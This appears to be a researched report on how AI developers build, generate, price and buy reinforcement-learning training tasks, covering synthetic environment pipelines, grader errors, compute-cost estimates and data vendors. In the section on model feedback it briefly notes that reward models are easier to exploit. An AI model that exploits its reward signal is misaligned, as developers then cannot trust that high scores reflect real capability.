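The general tasks, about 5% of the total, came from 1,827 environments that an agent built as follows:

1. DeepSeek gives the agent a category, such as planning a trip. The agent finds or invents the data and puts it in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data, such as one that lists a city's hotels.
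3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and a grader.
4. It runs the solution. If the grader rejects the result, the agent changes the solution or the grader until they agree.
5. It makes the task harder, updates the solution and grader, and adds tools if the task needs them.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the example of a traveller who wants three days of hotels, restaurants and attractions without repeating a city. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, the two restaurant meals together must cost less than 350, and cheaper hotels allow more spending. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a few lines of code can check a finished plan. Many useful tasks, such as writing a persuasive legal memo, can't be checked this way.

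DeepSeek then used the tasks for RL and kept only those its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes many impossible tasks, but it can miss an error that the solution and the grader share. If the agent reads the meal limit as 350 yuan for each restaurant, its grader will accept its wrong solution, and will also accept solutions from any model that makes the same mistake. A person who reads the request separately could catch this, but that would bring back some of the human work the method is meant to save.

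The tasks were hard enough to be useful. With one attempt at each of 50 sampled tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and GPT-5 solved 62%. DeepSeek also trained a model by RL on the general synthetic tasks alone, and reports substantial improvements on three outside benchmarks for tool use. A comparison model, which had RL only in coding and search, did not improve on those benchmarks. RL on the synthetic tasks therefore taught skills that RL in coding and search had not. The experiment didn't include tasks written by people, so it doesn't show whether experts would have produced better ones.

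### How often generated environments fail

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) published a similar pipeline, with detailed measurements, in *Agent World Model*. They gave a model the names of 100 popular websites, and it proposed 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services, with ten tasks for each. It then wrote a database, sample records, tools and graders for each application. This cost about $57 per 100 environments, or less than 6 cents a task. The environments are much simpler than the $20,000 website copies, because the model being trained calls tools and never sees a screen. On average, each has 18 database tables but only 129 records.

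Two models inspected 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. The bugs often affected only unusual actions, but they made between 11.5% and 14% of tasks impossible. Wang and colleagues had deliberately accepted errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage to save money. They cite the 24% to 28% of tasks that their models never solved during training as evidence that the tasks are hard, but some of those tasks may have been broken.

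Web environments can fail even more often. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks in unchecked model-written environments could be completed within a set limit. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults that prevented completion, and a single review by a model also missed many. Small models learned better in more thoroughly checked environments, because failures there usually resulted from the model's own mistakes.

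Changing the order of work can prevent some of these failures. Many systems write a task before confirming that it can be completed in the environment. *AutoGym* (2026) first writes a blueprint that sets out the valid solutions, what the environment must contain and how to check success, then builds the environment from it. *ASTRA* (2026) starts with a question and the smaller questions that lead to its answer, and checks them before building anything. DeepSeek's loop offers similar protection by requiring a working solution.

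Despite their faults, the environments in *Agent World Model* improved the models trained on them. After RL on 526 of the environments, a model with eight billion weights improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. But most of the gain on BFCLv3 was on simple tasks, where the score rose by 26.7 points, compared with 1.1 on hard ones. This is discouraging for a frontier developer, whose model probably handles the simple tasks already.

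More environments also helped. Training on only ten environments made a smaller model much worse, probably because it learned their quirks. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought further ones. However, *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results than competing methods with far fewer environments, so size alone does not make a collection good.

The starting material also matters. *EnvScaler* (2026) built its 191 environments around existing sets of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the eight-billion-weight model trained in those environments scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, beating their own model, but its score on BFCLv3 fell to 36.8, far below its score before training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks may overlap with τ²-bench. If so, the people who wrote those tasks strongly influenced what the model learned, even though software built the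 environments.

A developer could also replace the environment's software with a model that generates a reply to each action. When Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 and the same tasks, the eight-billion-weight model's score on BFCLv3 fell slightly. A model may lose track of changes that a database would store, such as a customer's cancelled order. This approach also requires a call to GPT-5 at every step.

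### Making generated tasks hard enough

*AutoGym* points out that a model that writes a task in one go tends to write one that similar models can already solve. DeepSeek's loop deals with this by making each task harder in stages. For its search tasks, DeepSeek had one agent look up an obscure subject and write a question with an answer. Several other agents then tried the question, and another agent checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer was right and every other answer was wrong.

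This rule favours faulty questions as well as hard ones, because agents that answer correctly will disagree with a wrong reference answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and the checking agent catches 40 of them. If the other agents all fail on a tenth of the 950 sound questions, 95 sound questions survive along with up to 10 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions can therefore rise from 5% to almost 10% despite the check.

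Z.ai used stronger models to avoid this problem. For mathematics and science, it kept questions that its previous model rarely or never solved but that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro could, because a question that a stronger model can solve is less likely to be broken. A developer whose own model is the strongest can't do this, and may have to ask people to check its questions.

### Feedback and rubrics from models

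Models now do much of the grading that contractors did for InstructGPT, and they do it cheaply. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 graded up to 1,024 rollouts for about $1.80, while an expert needed more than an hour for one GDPval comparison.

The judge model worked best when it had evidence from the environment. On BFCLv3, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 after training with a judge given only the record of each attempt, 60.0 with a program that checked the database, and 65.9 with a judge given both the record and the program's findings. A strict program can mark good work as failed because of a fault in the environment, which a judge may recognise. But judges are not fully consistent. When GPT-5.1 graded each of 100 attempts five times, its grades conflicted on about nine of them.

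Z.ai combines several graders for general conversation because each has a different weakness. *GLM-5* explains that fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models, like the one used to train InstructGPT, give steadier scores than models that write out an assessment, but they are easier to exploit.

Writing the rubric is harder to automate than applying it. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that the large developers were concentrating on human-made data. Some companies, including the start-up LLM Data Company, were trying to automate rubric writing. In one approach, a strong model extracts facts from reliable sources and turns them into criteria. For a company valuation, the model could look up the company's debt and require the answer to use the right figure. It would have more trouble identifying which mistakes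 would make a senior banker send the work back.

Research reports may be easier, because a model can check many of their claims against sources. *QUEST* (2026) trained a research agent entirely on synthetic tasks generated from tree-shaped rubrics, in which broad requirements divide into narrower ones. The paper reports that the agent did better overall than other recent open models and came close to or beat closed ones on eight benchmarks. This suggests that a developer can train a capable research agent without paying experts to write each rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubrics include what a professional reader would have asked for.

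### Tasks from users

A company with a popular product can also learn from what its customers do. Kourabi and Patel say such data let Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models without a large developer's resources. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a report that prints the wrong total, then rejects the assistant's first attempt and accepts its second. The company now has a real request, the code as it stood then, and one answer the customer preferred to another. To turn these into an RL task, it still has to restore the code in a separate environment and write a grader. The customer's acceptance is weak evidence that the answer is correct, since the customer may have missed a mistake.

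User data helps developers choose which tasks are worth training on, a problem the other methods leave unsolved. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a good task maker needs "to know how people are actually using these tools". A model can generate a thousand plausible shops without any information about which of the shops' chores people would give to an agent. However, customers tend to ask for what they think the product can do, so their requests may include few tasks that it cannot yet do.

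Access to this data is very unequal. Google owns widely used programs such as Docs and Sheets and can see how people work in them. Kourabi and Patel expected it to train on this behaviour eventually, but thought internal politics would delay it more than technical difficulty would. DeepSeek used no real users' requests for its V3.2 agent tasks.

### A prediction that developers would turn away

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (August 2025) predicted that AI developers would soon prefer fewer, better tasks. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. They expected that within about a year developers would spend a few thousand dollars on each task for their main models, and that they would move from procedurally generated tasks to ones made by full-time experts over months. They argued that the compute used to train on a task costs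 so much that saving money on the task itself is wasteful.

*TRACE* (2026) defines procedural generation as using a program to turn a random number into a task, with its starting state and grader. For the expenses program, the number could determine the receipts and the budget, and the grader would add up the total. The generator could produce a million correct claims, but they would all exercise the same few skills, so Erdil and colleagues were right that a frontier model would soon have nothing to learn from them.

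The year is over, and the developers that publish their methods still use machine-made tasks. DeepSeek reported its synthetic environments four months after the prediction, and Reflection's 2026 report describes mixing its own machine-made tasks with tasks it bought. Prices have not clearly reached the predicted level either, since $2,000 was the top of the usual range in Barber and Denain's interviews.

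Erdil and colleagues were closer to the truth about quality. DeepSeek has the agent solve each generated task, increases the difficulty, and discards tasks that its model can't solve in 100 attempts. Developers have improved cheap tasks by using more compute on them, a possibility that the prediction left out. This approach works when a program can check the result, and much less well when only an experienced person can.

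The evidence comes mainly from developers that publish technical reports, many of them Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less about their training tasks, and they may rely more on experts. Mercor's gross run rate doubled in the four months to July 2026, so machine-made tasks had not reduced overall demand for its contractors by then.

Z.ai has cheap alternatives to human work but still pays for it. It developed some of its mathematics and science questions with data vendors, including some that require outside tools. It also used replies written by skilled people as examples of style for its model. According to *GLM-5*, models trained only on model-written text drift towards wordy, formulaic answers.

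## Deciding how much to spend on each task

A developer can generate a software repair task for about eight cents or pay a vendor thousands of dollars for a banking task. The better choice depends partly on computing costs, because the model may attempt a task hundreds of times, and the computing for those attempts can cost more than the task itself.

### Market prices

The fullest public account of prices comes from interviews Barber and Denain published in January 2026. Several interviewees agreed that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks could reach $20,000, a price one founder called "rare but possible". Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at one of the newer model companies had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each.

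Later figures suggest that contracts are still about this size. In October 2026 Inc. Russia reported that Halluminate, the start-up that builds financial environments, had annualised revenue above $50 million. Halluminate's chief executive said that four of the five large American developers of closed models were paying customers. If those four account for all the revenue, they pay an average of more than $3 million each per quarter.

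Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave newer task prices in a summer 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He said Mercor charges between $50 and $10,000 per task, and a customer might pay $2,000 for a legal one. If a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, he explained, it costs Mercor $1,500, and the company adds a margin that depends on how distinctive the task is. A price of $2,000 would leave a gross margin of 25%, close to the 27% in Mercor's accounts for 2025.

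Most of Mercor's work probably costs less than this example. Foody said that its experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter. Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of 2026. If between half and two thirds of that came from the second quarter, and contractors received two thirds of the quarter's billings, they earned roughly $80 to $110 an hour. At a 33% margin, a ten-hour task would then sell for about $1,200 to $1,600.

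Foody also said that some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, a month's order would cost $100 million, about as much as Mercor billed all its customers in an average month of that half-year. Orders of this size must therefore be rare or consist mainly of cheaper tasks.

These figures aren't evidence that prices rose during 2026, since $2,000 was already at the top of the usual range in January and Foody was describing a specialised product. Foody said that Mercor bases its prices on what an improvement is worth to the customer, so two customers could pay different prices for similar work. A buyer can guard against overpaying by asking how many expert hours go into each task and what the experts earn.

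Competition, however, pushes prices down. Kourabi and Patel think this is partly why Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. They add that a lively market attracts investors, who can subsidise the vendors' costs. A low price may therefore mean that a vendor is efficient, skips some of the checking, or has investors paying for part of the work.

### What exclusivity adds

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A task that costs $500 under a non-exclusive deal would then cost $2,000 to $2,500 under an exclusive one.

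The premium roughly covers the vendor's lost sales. If Halluminate sold an environment to only one of its four large American customers, it would have to charge that customer four times as much to earn the same revenue. When fewer developers want an environment, the vendor loses fewer sales, and the buyer has a good argument for a smaller premium.

Paying for exclusivity keeps tasks away from competitors but doesn't make them any better for training. With $1 million, a developer could buy 2,000 shared tasks at $500 each or 400 to 500 exclusive ones of the same quality. Exclusivity matters most when a developer has found a kind of training that others have not. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a newsletter post aimed at data vendors, seanzcai describes Anthropic as seeking exclusivity when it finds a new format of environment but otherwise buying raw data.

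Developers trying to catch up have less reason to pay the premium. Foody said newer model companies tend to buy ready-made datasets, which Mercor builds at its own expense and sells to several customers. He put Mercor's investment in these datasets at hundreds of millions of dollars and argued that it makes no sense for ten developers to each build the same thing.

### The computing that a task uses

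Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize argued in August 2025 that developers should weigh the price of a task against the cost of training on it. They began with the length of a rollout. A typical attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task produced a transcript of about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience new training tasks already averaged around 100,000. Because Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing fivefold each year, Erdil and colleagues expected the average to reach half a million tokens a year later.

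They then valued each token at $15 per million, the retail price of output from xAI's Grok 4, and assumed 64 rollouts per task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480

This is the cost of using the task in one training run. Developers usually reuse tasks in research and in later models, and Erdil and colleagues assumed five uses, which brings the total to $2,400. With the 100,000-token rollouts of 2025, one run costs $96 and five cost $480. These totals explain why they considered spending much less than about $500 on a task already inefficient, and why they expected that figure to reach a few thousand dollars within a year.

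The result changes a lot with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the original estimate | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $96 | $480 |
| 1 million tokens per rollout | $960 | $4,800 |
| $30 per million tokens | $960 | $4,800 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| 16 rollouts | $120 | $600 |

With all three of the lower values together, five runs cost only $40. With a million tokens at $30 per million, they cost $9,600.

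The hardest tasks may call for the longest rollouts. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Toby Ord calculates that training a model on tasks at the edge of its abilities, which it completes half the time, would take more than a million output tokens per attempt. He points out that a pass-or-fail grader then gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens.

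Token prices in late 2026 support either the original $15 or a higher figure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the Chinese model Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, the same as Grok 4 a year earlier and roughly half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer whose model sells for about $30 would double the estimate.

But much of an agent's transcript is text that the model reads, such as files and error messages, and reading is cheaper than writing. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens. If the model wrote only a fifth of the 500,000 tokens and the developer paid for it to read each of the others once, a rollout would cost $2.70 instead of $7.50. The true cost is somewhat higher, because the model rereads earlier text as it works and because training processes the finished rollouts again to update the weights.

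The choice to use the retail price at all matters more. Erdil and colleagues use it because a developer could sell the same computing to customers. That is right if customers are waiting for capacity. If chips would otherwise stand idle overnight, training on them costs the developer little beyond electricity. In general, a developer pays much less to run the model than it charges. If the retail price is three times the cost, $15 becomes $5, and five runs cost $800.

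The number of rollouts is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues say the group size of 64 comes from DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek reports groups of 16 for R1-Zero. Still, 64 is reasonable for hard tasks, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees looked for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Five uses may be too many for a task that the model soon masters. If Halluminate's chief executive is right that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months, a task may be useful for only one or two flagship models. A developer could still use it to train smaller models, but their tokens cost less. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast. Training on the same task therefore costs less over time, even while new, harder tasks keep the average cost up.

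### Two actual training runs

Published training runs show how wide the range is. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* puts the computing cost of R1's RL stage at about $294,000, or $2 for each chip-hour that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero, R1 and their supporting data. At that rate, R1-Zero cost about $200,000, or 61 cents for each group of 16 attempts at a question. Computing costs this low give a developer no reason to pay $500 for a mathematics question.

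Office tasks cost much more to train on. Foody described a run in which Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing, or $278 a task, to train the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks. He said that the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. A frontier developer can spread that cost over several models, but a company that trains only one may spend far more on tasks than on computing.

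### A rule for dividing the budget

Erdil and colleagues call data and computing complementary, meaning that each is worth more when the developer has enough of the other. They compare buying cheap tasks for an expensive run to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. The comparison suggests spending more per task when the run is more expensive, but it doesn't show how much to spend. A simple model of the choice helps to estimate the amount.

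Suppose a developer has a fixed budget *B*, and each task costs *q* to buy and *c* in computing over its lifetime. The developer can then afford *B* / (*c* + *q*) tasks. Suppose also that a task's value is proportional to *q*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Doubling the price then makes a task 7% more valuable if *a* is 0.1, 23% if *a* is 0.3, and 41% if *a* is 0.5.

The value of the whole purchase is the number of tasks times the value of each, which is proportional to

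q^a / (c + q)

Raising *q* improves each task but leaves money for fewer of them. The best price is where a further 1% rise in the value of a task would also raise its total cost by 1%. In symbols, a/q = 1/(c + q), which gives

q = ac / (1 − a)

The developer should therefore spend the share *a* of its budget on buying tasks and the rest on computing. The table gives the best price for three levels of computing cost.

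| Computing per task | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | $53 | $206 | $480 |
| $2,400 | $267 | About $1,030 | $2,400 |
| $4,800 | $533 | About $2,060 | $4,800 |

Under this rule, the best price for a task doubles whenever the cost of computing doubles, as Erdil and colleagues predicted. But their advice to spend about as much on a task as on its computing holds only if *a* is around 0.5, and they give no evidence for that value. The value of *a* is unknown and probably varies by field, because an extra $500 may improve a legal rubric a lot but barely improve a planted software bug.

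A developer loses little by paying somewhat more or less than the best price. With $2,400 of computing per task and *a* at 0.3, paying $500 or $2,000 instead of $1,030 still gives about 95% of the greatest possible value. Paying $100 gives 68%, but that share falls to 39% if *a* is 0.5 and rises to 97% if *a* is 0.1. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of *a*, enough to tell whether paying more makes tasks much better or hardly any better.

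The developer could estimate *a* with a small trial, buying some tasks at $250 and some at $1,000, training on equal numbers of each, and comparing the gains. If the $1,000 tasks improve the model twice as much, *a* is about 0.5, and if they improve it 1.5 times as much, *a* is about 0.3.

The rule is an illustration that simplifies real tasks in several ways. For example, tasks often overlap, so the thousandth expense claim teaches a model less than the tenth, but the rule assumes that doubling the number of tasks doubles their total value. If doubling the number raised total value by only 74%, the best price per task in the example would rise from $1,030 to $1,440, because buying more tasks would add less value relative to buying better ones.

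Price is also a poor measure of quality. Exclusivity quadruples the price without changing the task, and a vendor can make a task harder without making it more useful. "Difficulty, in isolation, is cheap," seanzcai writes, since anyone can write a test that models fail. Buyers want a task on which the model can improve with a reasonable amount of training. If a model fails 200 times in a row at $7.50 an attempt, the developer has spent $1,500 without changing the model's weights. In the rule, *q* should therefore include only money that makes the task better.

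Better tasks can also cost more to train on. A five-hour banking assignment needs a longer rollout than a short question about a spreadsheet, so *c* rises along with *q*. The expensive task is therefore worse value than the rule suggests, unless the model also learns more from the longer work.

A developer can judge some spending without knowing *a*. Suppose one task in five has a faulty grader, and a two-hour review at $85 an hour would catch half of the faulty graders. The review costs $170 per task and avoids spending a tenth of the computing on faulty tasks. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the review saves $240 and pays for itself. If computing costs $480, the review saves only $48, and the developer has to justify it by the harm that faulty tasks do to the model.

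### Arguments for paying less

About two weeks after Mechanize's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that the compute for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. He had not yet seen Mechanize's figures. He thought it reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on the environment as on the compute.

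When a reader pointed him to Mechanize's post, Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought it overstated average spending within a year by perhaps ten times or more. The two estimates use similar numbers of rollouts, since five uses of a task with 64 attempts each make 320. They differ on the cost of each attempt, which is $7.50 for Mechanize and at most a dollar for Greenblatt. The reader pointed out that half a million tokens was not especially high for hard software tasks, which often run into the millions. Greenblatt answered that he expected developers to train on many smaller tasks, often without long reasoning, and that retail prices could easily be three times the cost of the computing. He accepted that the gap between the two estimates was smaller for the hardest tasks.

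The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks to count. The prices that Barber and Denain reported four months later are consistent with both views. A tenth of "a few thousand dollars" is a few hundred, near the bottom of their range, while Mercor's $2,000 legal tasks are close to Mechanize's prediction. An average weighted by the number of tasks would resolve the disagreement, but neither buyers nor sellers publish one.

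Greenblatt also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing used to train with them. Under the rule above, a developer would choose that split if *a* were about 0.09. But his reason was that developers already have an industrial process for buying more computing, whereas it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly and well. If he is right, developers may spend little on tasks even though better tasks would be worth the money.

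Cheap generated tasks pose a more basic challenge to Mechanize's argument, because Mechanize assumes that a developer trains on every task it acquires. A developer can instead generate many cheap tasks, try each a few times and train only on the best. The LEGO-RL project, for example, made four attempts at each of 21,681 tasks and kept 2,699, which is about 32 trial rollouts per task kept. At $15 per million tokens, those trials would cost $48 per kept task with rollouts of 100,000 tokens, and about $240 with rollouts of 500,000 tokens, which is still at the low end of market prices for tasks. The tasks kept are suitably difficult, and most of their cost is computing instead of expert labour.

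Trial rollouts can't show whether the grader is right, though, and this matters most outside software. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that models can do much of the filling of an environment with documents, but people still have to write most of the tasks. A model asked to list its own mistakes "might get half of them right and half wrong", he said, which is too much noise for training. He made exceptions for some coding tasks and for training a weaker model on tasks written by a stronger one. For these, a few dollars a task may be enough. For legal work at the limit of what the best models can do, the developer probably has to pay for hours of an expert's time.

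Both Foody and Mechanize earn money when developers agree that good tasks need expensive human work; Mechanize specialises in software engineering environments. This doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and a buyer can substitute its own figures. The buyer should be more cautious about the step from "computing is expensive" to "expensive tasks are better", because the seller offers no measurements to support it.

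### Paying the authors of existing text

A very different estimate suggests that data should be the largest cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write, from scratch, the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For most of the models, this would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training them. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

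The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a novel. Under the same assumptions, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. Even at these rates, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue for three of the ten developers examined.

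Kandpal and Raffel use these figures to argue that developers owe compensation to the people whose writing they used. Opponents reply that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that people don't normally pay the full cost of producing what they learn from. That dispute is about fairness and copyright, and settling it would not help a developer decide what to pay for its next accounting task. A developer can collect existing web pages for almost nothing, whatever they cost to write, but the price of a new accounting task has to cover the time of the person who makes it.

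The cost of producing a work also differs from its value in training. Kandpal and Raffel's calculation assigns the same cost to a badly written novel and a good one of the same length, and it doesn't measure how much worse a model would be without either one. A developer buying a task needs to know how much the task will improve the model and how else it could spend the money.

If developers had to pay for text, they would probably buy much less of it. Kandpal and Raffel propose research on "price-optimal" models, which would divide a fixed budget between acquiring text and training on it. A buyer of RL tasks faces the same trade-off. They cite earlier work in which models trained four times on the same text lost little quality, so a developer could buy a quarter as much text.

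## Choosing between vendors and an in-house team

Mercor keeps about a third of what a developer pays it for a task. The developer could keep that money by directly recruiting the people who do the tasks, such as accountants. But it would have to pay for its own recruiters, managers and software, even in months when it had no work for them.

Suppose an in-house team costs $25 million a year, not counting the pay of the people who write the tasks. A developer that would otherwise spend $100 million a year with a vendor at a 33% margin avoids paying $33 million in margin, so it saves $8 million overall. If it would spend only $50 million, it avoids $16.5 million in margin and loses $8.5 million overall. The two options cost the same when vendor spending would be about $76 million a year. Irregular demand makes the vendor more attractive, because if the developer needs 500 accountants in March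 and none in June, the vendor can offer them other customers' projects.

Vendors are also faster, and they may already have learned from mistakes on earlier customers' orders which instructions accountants misread. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts typically last at least a quarter, so a dissatisfied developer can leave fairly soon.

Besides saving the vendor's margin, an in-house team helps keep the developer's plans private. A vendor that receives an order for 5,000 hospital billing tasks learns what the developer's next model should be good at. Vendors often hide the customer's name from contractors, but their own managers know it and can take that knowledge to another job. In-house task writers can also see what happens when a model trains on their work, while an outside vendor may never find out that its grader accepted an incorrect tax return.

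### How the large developers buy

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel compared the buying habits of the main developers. They stated some findings as fact and others only as beliefs.

| Developer | Reported approach | Presented as |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Is often the first customer of new environment companies, with exclusive contracts | Fact |
| Anthropic | Works with more than a dozen environment companies and sets technical standards for them in most fields | Belief |
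| OpenAI | Buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall | Belief |
| OpenAI | Is building its own human-data team and has an internal platform for contractors, called Feather | Fact |
| Google DeepMind | Lets researchers in different teams drive the buying of environments | Fact |
| xAI | Has recruited its own AI tutors since its launch | Fact |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Buy from Surge AI | Belief |

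Anthropic sometimes advises its suppliers on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think it wants enough competing vendors to bring prices down. They counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all of them new, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some companies that small will fail or change owners. Common standards for how environments start, reset and return scores let Anthropic replace one supplier's spreadsheet program with another's without changing its training system. But Anthropic has to manage many suppliers at once, and its advice may also help competitors, because a start-up can use what it has learned for its next customer.

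OpenAI spends more because it is working on more projects at once, including an agent that operates websites and a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is building an in-house team so that it can rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and Kourabi and Patel expect the team to get more data for the same money. OpenAI was still a Mercor customer in July 2026.

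At Google, the researcher who runs an experiment can choose its environment, which should help the environment suit the experiment. But two teams could each pay for a copy of the same program without knowing it, and separate small orders give Google less bargaining power. These problems matter less while volumes are low. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as pre-training, and they think Google still spent relatively little on post-training Gemini 3.

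xAI's tutors give it direct control over the work, but xAI must then find its own radiologists and tax lawyers. A developer can avoid this by employing generalists and supervisors itself and using vendors for specialists.

### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI for $14 billion and chose Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its superintelligence effort. These terms come from Briefly's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team*, which reproduces part of a Business Insider story. Scale had been one of the largest suppliers to Meta's competitors. Kourabi and Patel report that several of them mostly stopped giving Scale work because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most.

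Kourabi and Patel describe Scale as mostly absorbed by Meta, but Scale's spokesperson told Business Insider that only a small number of employees had moved to Meta as part of the deal. Scale kept some data contracts and was still describing new training projects in February 2026, but it did far less work for the leading developers than before.

The size of the gap Scale left is uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, next to a chart credited to their own firm and to Sacra, which estimates private companies' revenue. Such estimates may count a whole year's sales or, as Mercor's announcements do, a run rate, so a lower published figure for 2024 may not contradict theirs.

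Mercor's growth gives some idea of how quickly other vendors took over. Its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in March 2025, three months before Meta's purchase, to $500 million in September, three months after it. The increase is more than a quarter of Kourabi and Patel's figure for Scale. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since Mercor was already expanding and developers had begun moving to other vendors such as Surge before the deal. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel believed Surge's annualised revenue was close to $1 billion, and Mercor's reached that level around March. Within nine months of the deal, developers could therefore buy from two independent vendors of about that size.

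Meta's purchase doesn't seem to have deprived its competitors of data for long, though billings don't show whether the replacement work was as good or how many new contractors had to learn guidelines that Scale's contractors already knew. The purchase did more damage to Scale, whose customers competed with one another and had trusted it partly because none of them owned it.

### The breach at Mercor

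On 30 March 2026, a group known as Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier to Meta. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts and source code. The alleged asking price for non-exclusive use was $1 million, less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day. If the files contained finished datasets, a competitor could have bought months of expert work at that price.

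It is unclear how much of that work leaked. Mercor said its internal investigation had found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data, according to Outlook Business. Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly because the breach might have exposed how developers build their models. It had still not resumed work in late July, according to 茄子.

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed with Mercor. They may have judged the risk differently than Meta did, or had more work under way at Mercor and more to lose by leaving. Meta also owned nearly half of another vendor. Despite losing Meta, Mercor doubled its run rate in the four months to July. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, twice its October 2025 valuation.

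A developer with an in-house team can suffer a breach too, but a vendor that serves several developers holds secrets from all of them in one place. A developer can limit the damage by keeping its training results on its own computers and giving each vendor only the specifications for that vendor's order. This makes the work slower to manage and prevents vendors from seeing how their tasks perform in training.

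### Buying the supplier

Google has sought to hire people who build environments, as well as order the environments themselves. On 5 August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating to license technology from Mechanize, which builds software-engineering environments, and to hire some of its staff. Google wanted better coding models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). In May Mechanize had released a test that gives a model 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch.

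Google's deal with Mechanize could be worth more than $1.5 billion, though the terms could still change, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million a few months earlier. It had about 35 employees, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep ownership of its technology, according to a second 凤凰网 account. Google's licence would not be exclusive.

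In September, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed another Business Insider report, which said Google had completed its deal to hire Mechanize staff. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there. Mechanize has a new chief executive and is expected to continue its other business. 新浪网 describes the terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, so the final price is unclear. Besiroglu also co-wrote Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks and co-founded Epoch AI, which published Barber and Denain's interviews.

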